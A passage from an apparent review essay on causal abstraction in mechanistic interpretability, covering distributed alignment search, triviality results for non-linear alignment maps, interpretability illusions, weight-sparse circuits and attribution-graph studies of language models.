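So a rotation revealed the three-step algorithm, but none of the groupings of neurons that were tested did. The higher score in the last column for both comparisons shows that the search missed some groupings, so another grouping might do better. The rotation scores are also probably slightly inflated, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to fit the rotation. But the gap between 1.00 and 0.73 is large. In the second layer, the best rotation for both comparisons reached only 0.67, and in the third it was close to chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons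 by then.

The last row of the table covers an algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. This algorithm would also solve the task, but no rotation made the network behave as if it worked that way, so distributed alignment search doesn't succeed with every correct algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried the method on untrained networks, which answer at chance. It couldn't raise the accuracy of small networks, but it did better when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the layer is very wide.

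They also searched the dimensions that represented "the first pair matches" for the identity of the first object, using another rotation. The accuracy was 0.51, no better than chance. This suggests that the network stores the relation between the two objects there, not the objects themselves.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, an early language model further trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The natural algorithm has a variable for whether one word implies the other, and distributed alignment search found dimensions that matched this variable with 100% accuracy. But those dimensions contained separate representations of the two words. Each swap moved both words together, which affects the answer in the same way as moving the relation between them. Perfect accuracy therefore showed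 that the dimensions carried enough information to determine the relation, but not that the network had already computed it.

### Circuits and algorithms as causal models

The hand-built and trained equality networks are a clear case of multiple realisation. The hand-built one stores the variable "the first pair matches" in two units, while the trained one spreads it over a layer. The networks share more than their answers, because replacing this variable in either one changes its output as the same algorithm predicts.

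The framework also weakens the claim that circuits are real causes and algorithms are only labels for them, because a circuit is itself a simplified causal model of a network. *Causal Abstraction* treats circuit analysis as a special case in which the higher-level model has an input, an output and a switch that cuts every connection outside the circuit. The claim about the circuit is correct if the behaviour persists when the experimenter turns the switch on. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise treats hand-written algorithms, pruned networks and circuits as candidate higher-level models of the same network.

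If we accept that an attention head has effects because intervening on it changes the output, we should accept the same about B₁. A reductionist can reasonably point out that the circuit contains details the algorithm omits, but omitting them doesn't make the algorithm causally unreal.

The full network, a circuit and an algorithm can all be correct descriptions at once, so none of this determines which one to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. They think a good explanation should help people predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who has learned the three-step algorithm from shapes and faces should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. An alignment map that works only on the original objects would give no reason to expect this.

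### When the match is only approximate

Most higher-level models in science are approximate. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give the example of El Niño, which earlier researchers had modelled with one coarse variable for equatorial Pacific winds and another for sea temperatures. The model was informative, but its predictions only approximated the detailed measurements. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the two sides of the consistency equation and take the largest value over all permitted interventions. A distance of zero means the abstraction is exact. They don't prescribe how to measure distance, because researchers care about different variables.

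The hand-built equality network is an example if its inputs can be any whole number from 0 to 200. When both pairs differ, with *a* the larger difference and *b* the smaller, the value before the final ReLU is 0.01*a* − 1.99*b*, which is above zero if *a* is more than 199 times *b*. So if one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1, the network outputs "no", although the right answer is "yes" because neither pair matches. With random inputs, this happens about one time in a million.

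Under a worst-case measure, that one kind of error makes the algorithm score as badly as if it failed constantly. Beckers and colleagues point out that worst cases can be absurd. For example, a room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but a heater with a fan wouldn't produce that. They therefore also define a measure that weights each intervention by its likelihood. Interchange-intervention accuracy is an average of this kind, computed only from the final answer. For random swaps in the equality network, it would be about 99.9999%.

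Someone could also add the exception to the algorithm, which would then match the network every time. Strictly speaking, the network implements this longer algorithm and not the simple one. Geiger, Harding and Icard give two reasons why the simple one might still explain more. The wider system might correct the exceptional answers as errors, in which case the simple algorithm describes the answers the corrections are meant to produce. Simpler algorithms may also predict new cases better. The "no" also counts as a mistake only under the simple algorithm, since the longer one outputs "no" too. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it, so the choice of algorithm affects whether the network's internal states represent sameness.

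The better algorithm here depends on what someone wants to know. Anyone who needs to know when the network fails should include the exception, because it is a general rule that also predicts errors on numbers above 200. The exception adds little to an explanation of how the network usually gets the right answer.

The choice is harder when the match is much worse. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a success rate of 70% means that an algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and used distributed alignment search to look for intermediate steps in each layer. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but X + Y fitted better than X + Z or Y + Z,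 probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z.

A model whose only variable is the total X + Y + Z fitted perfectly in every layer, but it doesn't show how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both an explanation's accuracy and its strength, which is the share of inputs for which it includes a real intermediate step. They then let different algorithms cover different inputs. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 short logical expressions. When they required every swap to succeed, two of the candidate algorithms each covered less than half of the expressions alone but 88% together. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, every candidate covered all 64, so that threshold could not distinguish between them.

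The combined models show which inputs each algorithm fits, but not why. The procedure assigns inputs to algorithms based on which swaps succeeded, so some of the gain comes from selecting favourable cases. A combined model would be more convincing if researchers specified in advance which inputs each algorithm covers, for example "when X is at most 3", and the model then succeeded on new inputs.

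Even perfect interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee an exact abstraction, because it depends only on the output, and an intermediate variable could still behave differently from its counterpart in the algorithm. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations. They also made versions of each system in which the explanation was wrong. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished the right explanations from the wrong ones, and only when they also intervened on the parts that an explanation leaves out. Their own measure includes these interventions and can give a stable result with as few as 30 interventions in total.

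Testing the omitted parts makes sense when an explanation implies that they are irrelevant, as a circuit does for most of a network. But the algorithm for the equality network omits the second-layer units because they only pass on the results of the two comparisons, so changing them changes the answer even though the abstraction is exact. Before testing an omitted part, an experimenter therefore has to decide whether the explanation implies that the part is irrelevant or leaves it out as a step between two of its variables.

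## Why passing the test does not single out one explanation

Causal abstraction is a demanding test, but a network can pass it for several different algorithms. If the alignment map is flexible enough, the network can even pass the test for algorithms unrelated to how it works. Philosophers encountered an early version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to compute something.

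### Rocks and walls

In 1988, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that such claims threaten computational theories of the mind, because if rocks and walls implement the same programs as brains, implementing a program can't be what gives a brain its mind.

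The proof works by relabelling. Suppose an automaton passes through states A, B and A again. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, so call its states over three seconds r1, r2 and r3. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2", then the rock has also passed through A, B and A.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because implementation requires more than Putnam assumed. The labels cover only what the rock actually did, while a real implementation would also have moved correctly from states it was never in. Chalmers also required the automaton's states to have parts, each with its own physical counterpart, and these counterparts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputed the appeal to what a system would have done. That dispute is mostly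 about minds, but someone explaining a neural network wants to know what it would have done and can find out by intervening.

Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements, since it matches variables to parts of the network and checks what happens when they change. Geiger and colleagues concede that it is still vulnerable to arguments like Putnam's, and they describe a 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

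### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem. It allows the alignment map to be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
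2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same activations. The third can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, where a few tokens may never be the model's top prediction, but this seems rare.

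XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, shows how the proof works. We can number the four possible inputs so that (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. We can then choose an alignment map that turns a layer's activations on input *n* into the pair (*n*, *n*). The first number stands for the algorithm's variable and the second is spare. Since the first number identifies the input, it determines the value of any variable the algorithm might compute from that input.

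Next comes an interchange intervention with base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 0). Copying the first number from the source run gives the pair (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so we are free to decide which activations the map should turn it back into. We work out what the algorithm predicts, then choose activations that make the network give that answer. Here are two algorithms for XOR that disagree about this swap:

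| Algorithm | Its variable, taken from (1, 0) | Last step, using (0, 1) | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the first input, then check whether it differs from the second | 1 | The second input is also 1 | 0 |
| Check whether at least one input is 1, then check that they are not both 1 | 1 | The inputs are not both 1 | 1 |

One map sends (3, 2) to activations that produce 0, and another sends it to activations that produce 1, so the same network passes the test for both algorithms. The same method works for all 12 mixed pairs like (3, 2). It also works with infinitely many inputs, because each answer has more activation patterns than there are mixed pairs, so every pair can have its own pattern and the map stays one-to-one.

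In this construction, the alignment map does the computing, and the network supplies only different activations for different inputs and a way to produce each answer.

### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used neurons as they are, the next were linear, and the most complex were reversible neural networks of varying depth.

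The first task was to compare two pairs of objects. As in the earlier experiments, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first. A ten-layer non-linear map worked almost perfectly in all three layers. So whether the network appears to have merged the two comparisons by the third layer depends on which maps the researcher allows. With the most complex maps, even a network with random weights scored over 80%.

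For the indirect object task, the proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Changing it should switch the answer from one name to the other. Sutter and colleagues applied non-linear maps to the middle layers of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing. The 31M and 70M models never learned the task even with full training, and the maps could still align them with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training.

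These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption is that the network performs the task. If a map can make an untrained network behave like an algorithm for identifying the indirect object, most of the algorithm must be in the map.

The experiments fell short of the theorem in another way. One algorithm for comparing pairs stores the first object and leaves the comparisons to the last step. For this algorithm, no map scored much above 50%, which is chance. With 1.28 million training examples, the non-linear map scored no more than 55% even on those examples. With only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them, which looks more like memorising the examples than discovering something about the network. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to fit the very complicated function that the proof describes.

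Simpler maps also worked better as training went on. The 410M model began to learn the indirect object task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. This suggests that training arranges the relevant information so that a simple map can find it. If so, a map's success is some evidence about the network when the map is simple, but almost none when it has eight layers. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have been doing part of it themselves.

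### Counting every explanation of a small network

Unrestricted maps are only one source of the problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched for explanations using both usual methods.

The first way starts from circuits. The researchers tried removing every possible combination of units and connections and kept the 85 subgraphs that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the gates together computed XOR and matched the activations. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

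One unit can have two readings. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The unit is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and an AND gate if we count only 2 as true. The rest of the circuit can exclude one of these readings. If the only other unit is an AND gate, this one cannot be an AND gate too, because both would output 0 for (0, 0) and (0, 1), and XOR gives these inputs different answers. Méloux and colleagues counted only the interpretations that passed this kind of check.

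The second way starts from algorithms. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement and tested two. For each, they searched for groups of units that matched its intermediate variables with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms fitted, and the researchers found 159 mappings across the two, even after discarding those contained in larger ones.

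They then repeated the search on many networks, varying the number of units in each hidden layer. The totals are medians for networks with at least one explanation:

| Search | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Mappings for algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. If anything, the circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the denser circuits to save time.

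The totals fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because a network with more to do has fewer spare units. The decline was statistically significant up to four gates and then levelled off. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, are less ambiguous than these networks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

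Both circuits and algorithms are far from unique as explanations, and their totals aren't comparable because the researchers tested only two of the 56 algorithms on the first network. These numbers therefore give no reason to prefer one kind of explanation over the other. Someone who rejects higher-level variables because several sets of them fit would have to reject circuits for the same reason.

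Some of these explanations are compatible. A network may contain two circuits that can each compute XOR, just as the copying circuits in Pythia models differed because more than one route was sufficient. A unit can also make two distinctions, separating (0, 0) from the other inputs and (1, 1) from the other inputs. The explanations conflict over which distinction the later units use. Shagrir earlier raised a similar problem for Chalmers's theory, which allows one physical system to implement several automata at once.

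### Restricting the alignment map

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, because a rotation can't send each mixed pair to whatever activations the researcher chooses. Linear maps also have some independent support, since a later part of the network can easily read information that is available linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly.

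Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a nonlinear representation in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They trained the networks to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the list as the order of magnitude along that direction. When the same symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along one line, so no linear map could separate them. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have missed this mechanism. Allowing only linear maps also makes it impossible to test whether networks represent things linearly, because the method assumes that they do.

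Researchers had the same trouble with probes. A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, so its success reveals little about the network. Researchers proposed remedies such as measuring how much a probe could memorise and counting the bits needed to describe it, but they never agreed on one.

Counting the bits needed to describe the network would at least show what is wrong with the map in the XOR example. Tyler Millhouse suggests that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. Here, the map has to contain the whole algorithm to choose the right activations for each mixed pair, so the description of the network includes the algorithm twice and would be shorter without the map. This is a good reason to reject extreme maps, though it sets no exact limit on how complex a map may be.

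However, simple maps do not guarantee a unique explanation. The 159 mappings in the XOR network used only groups of units, with no rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between two models under interventions does not determine where the lower-level model represents each higher-level variable.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

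Even a map onto a single direction can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which patching one direction changes the output through a pathway that the network wasn't using.

Suppose a layer has two activations, *d* and *m*. *d* is −1 when a sentence names two people in one order and 1 when it names them in the other, but it has no effect on later layers. *m* does affect later layers, but it is 0 for both orders. So (*d*, *m*) is (−1, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run, and neither activation causes the difference in the network's answers.

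Suppose the experimenter patches the diagonal direction, which points equally along *d* and *m*. The two runs differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base run gives (0, 1). This sets *m* to 1, a value it never has on these sentences, and the answer changes. Copying both activations instead would have given (1, 0), leaving *m* at 0 and the answer unchanged.

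Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP block of GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task. The part of the direction that later layers ignore distinguished the two name orders much better than the part that affected the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP block increased it by 8%.

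In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that such results may reflect how researchers evaluate an intervention, and that whether they are illusions depends on what counts as a cause. They also argued that directions found by distributed alignment search are still useful for predicting and controlling what a model does.

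The comparison with patching the whole block is not decisive by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. Checking for unusually large activations doesn't help much either, because a patch along one direction never moves the activations further than the full difference between the two runs. In the example above, the patch moves them by 1.4, and the runs are 2 apart.

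The two sides are partly defending different claims. Moving the activations along the diagonal does change the answer, which may be all that someone trying to steer a model needs. But an explanation of the network's behaviour has to describe how the network normally chooses its answer, and it doesn't normally choose it that way, because *m* is always 0. A better test patches only the part of the direction that later layers can read. In the example, this doesn't change the answer, which shows that the earlier effect was an illusion.

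### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues instead respond to the theorem by accepting that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, however complicated the map, because the map provides a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say a claim of this kind can be true without explaining anything. They think it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction if we wanted to account for only one fixed list of inputs and outputs. In practice, though, researchers see a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The tasks also tend to be open-ended.

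So they look for maps that keep working on inputs the researcher didn't use to find them. They expect a map to do this if it picks out something "native to how the system works", and they doubt that a contrived map would. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who used variables located with linear maps to predict how models respond to new versions of a task.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their main tests used new sentences but reused names the map had been trained on, and an untrained 410M model with random weights scored 100%. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer align the random model with the algorithm. They could still align the trained model perfectly using a non-linear map and fairly well using a linear one.

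That result covers only one task and one size of model, so a general map may still exist for the random network. By the second assumption, the network's activations still contain the whole sentence, so a larger map trained on more names might learn to work out who gave what to whom. The map would then generalise because it had learned the task itself, even though the network had not. To guard against this, researchers can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much better the trained one does.

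Testing generalisation also can't distinguish between explanations that agree on all the inputs of interest. XOR has four inputs, and each explanation that Méloux and colleagues counted already covers all four. A researcher could try intermediate values, such as ½, but would first have to decide whether the explanation is meant to cover them.

### Testing the parts an explanation leaves out

A third reply is to make the test harder by also intervening on the parts an explanation leaves out. In the 2026 benchmark by Méloux and colleagues, the only measures that reliably rejected wrong explanations were those that included these interventions. The benchmark covered ten systems, including a simulated gas, predator and prey populations, a gene network, the 6502 microprocessor, and a small transformer compiled from a known program.

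Méloux and colleagues call their own measure the Causal Abstraction Error. For a single intervention, it compares two results:

error = distance between (the explanation's prediction) and (the system's actual result, translated into the explanation's terms)

The measure averages this over many random interventions. In one version, the experimenter chooses a value for a higher-level variable and randomly picks one of the lower-level states that realise it, which tests whether the choice of state matters. In the other, the experimenter starts from a random lower-level change and translates it upwards. Both versions can change several variables at once and compare intermediate variables as well as the answer. They also treat everything the explanation leaves out as one dummy variable. The experimenter sometimes fills those parts with noise, which should change nothing if the explanation is right.

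Six controlled experiments each paired a valid explanation with an invalid one that is hard to distinguish from it by observation. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected the invalid explanation in two of the six. The new measure detected it in four without the dummy variable and in all six with the dummy variable. In one experiment, however, adding the dummy variable meant that noise in the omitted parts sometimes raised the valid explanation's error too, so the measure needed more interventions to separate the two.

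The number of interventions needed to detect a false explanation depends on how rarely it makes mistakes. The compiled transformer ranked the tokens in a list by size. Méloux and colleagues tested a false explanation that goes wrong only when the first token is the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. They needed about 2.5ℓ interventions for a 95% chance of noticing the mistake, or roughly 25 for lists of ten. The depth and width of the transformer made no difference. But at the same rate, a mistake that affects one input in a million would take millions of interventions to detect.

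The benchmark is good evidence that false explanations can pass some common measures, but it is less useful for choosing among several explanations that pass. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Causal Abstraction Error evaluates whatever explanation and map a researcher supplies, and that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

Testing the parts that such a map omits won't necessarily expose it, because overwriting omitted parts can change the answer even when the abstraction is exact. This happens with the second-layer units of the hand-built equality network. In the XOR example, overwriting the spare second number would also change the answer, but that would not by itself show that something is wrong.

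### Whether one explanation is enough

Some philosophers and researchers would say it is unreasonable to demand a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that people prefer a single coherent explanation partly for psychological reasons. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it, it may not matter that other explanations exist.

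Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In the small networks, selecting for sparsity still left several candidates, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to dismiss a completely different explanation only because it uses one more unit. They also suggest requiring an explanation to meet several different criteria, as neuroscientists do, which should at least rule out explanations that pass one test by luck.

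How much it matters that several explanations pass the test depends on how they differ. A circuit and an algorithm can both be correct because they describe the network at different levels of detail. But if two algorithms predict different results for the same physical change to the network, they can't both be right, and an experiment can decide between them. The two XOR algorithms in the table avoid this conflict only because each has its own map, so "the same swap" means a different change to the activations for each. If the researcher fixes the map before choosing the algorithm, at most one of them can predict the result of that swap correctly.

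Some explanations may predict the same result for every intervention that anyone can perform. Dennett would say that there is then no further fact about which explanation is right, as he said of two interpretations of one person's beliefs. A realist could still hold that one of them is true, but no experiment on the network would show which.

Uniqueness matters most when someone uses an explanation to rule something out. Showing that one circuit computes XOR doesn't rule out that other parts of the network compute it too. An engineer who disables that circuit to remove the behaviour may find that one of the other 84 circuits still produces it.

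## What circuits and higher-level variables have each delivered in language models

Since 2025, researchers have used both circuits and higher-level variables to predict what language models will do on new inputs, control their behaviour and expose faults that ordinary testing misses. The two sets of results are hard to compare, partly because the best-known circuit studies also depend on higher-level variables.

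### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP neurons using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges show how the features influence one another. Error nodes represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them.

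One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Even a pruned graph for such a prompt is complicated, so the researchers manually grouped features with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes", with labels such as "Texas" and "say Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut that skips the intermediate step.

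A supernode is a higher-level variable, because many combinations of active features count as "Texas" being on. Lindsey and colleagues also tested the graph by intervening on whole supernodes. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original model and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. They chose the groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Some internal effects were bound to match the graph because the procedure holds earlier activations in place, so changes in the answer are better evidence.

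Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Interpreting a graph is also slow. Birardi (2025) estimates in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that an experienced person can need about two hours to interpret the graph for a single prompt, and proposes automatically grouping features that respond similarly across a set of related prompts. Software already draws the graph, so much of the remaining work is getting from features to higher-level variables.

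### Training models to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits readable without a replacement network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

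They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits are much more detailed than a diagram of attention heads, because each node is a single neuron or channel (one coordinate that a component reads or writes) and each edge is a single weight. At the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

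The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and uses 9 of the 41 edges connecting its main components to the rest of the network. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

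Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. Although the network was built to have readable circuits, in a few places they merged nodes that seemed redundant before they had an explanation, much as Lindsey and colleagues had grouped features. Gao and colleagues warn that such merging can hide cases where one node does several jobs.

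A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this isn't true of dense models.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. They therefore trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using simple maps called bridges to translate activations between the two. Changing the "quote type" channel in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second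 test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe both results as preliminary.

### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

Another of the sparse circuits let the researchers predict errors they had not yet seen. The task was to close a list with one bracket if it was flat and two if it was nested. An attention head in the circuit attends almost equally to every earlier token, so it averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. A second head then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

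To see why this can fail, suppose that each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. In ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should close it with only one bracket. Adding unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

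The prediction follows from "average, then threshold", which describes an algorithm without mentioning any particular head. But the researchers found the averaging by studying the circuit, and someone who knew only that the model tracks nesting depth would have had no reason to expect the errors. The result in dense models suggests that those models average too, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

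In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) started from higher-level variables instead. They wanted to predict whether Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a question correctly when the wording or format differed from anything used to develop the predictor. For each of five tasks, they took a higher-level algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables in the model.

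In the indirect object task, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers copy the variable's value from the model's run on a new prompt into its runs on several prompts that it handles correctly. If these runs then produce the names that the value implies, the model has probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation.

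They compared it with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict whether its answer is right. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are results for one kind of change in each task, using the best version of each method that Huang and colleagues report:

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
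|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, question rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of 10 such settings. Its advantage was largest where researchers already knew the algorithm well, as in the first two rows. The exam covers subjects from law to algebra that share little except the multiple-choice format, so the higher-level model of it is very incomplete. On exam questions in the usual format, the language model's confidence predicted its accuracy slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

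A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of probe and changes only which activations it reads. Probes that read the causal variables beat probes that read the remaining activations in 7 of the 10 settings. They lost by 0.01 or less in two of the other three, but did clearly worse on indirect object prompts with new templates, scoring 0.67 against 0.75. Locating the variable usually helps, but the results also depend on how the experimenter uses it.

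Huang and colleagues also suggest that when two candidate locations for a variable have similar interchange-intervention accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts whether the model answers correctly. This puts into practice the requirement that an explanation should extend to new cases. Variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 1. Some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

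### A shared workspace

The most extensive evidence for higher-level variables in a large commercial model comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They computed one direction per layer for every token in the vocabulary, averaging over 1,000 prompts to remove prompt-specific effects. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, can reproduce.

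Another higher-level variable is how strongly an activation points in the "spider" direction. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" values while leaving the rest of the activation alone changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

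The "spider" direction might already have contained the answer "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the model, so it probably changed a real intermediate step.

They also built a second representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Only about 10–15% of its variation lay in the J-space. Swapping that part gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest. The success rate for swapping the rest fell to 6% when they also held the J-space part fixed. This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance, because once the J-space value is fixed, most of the remaining detail makes little difference to the answer.

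The same variable can also feed many different computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to China's. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the directions for number words may not match the ones it uses.

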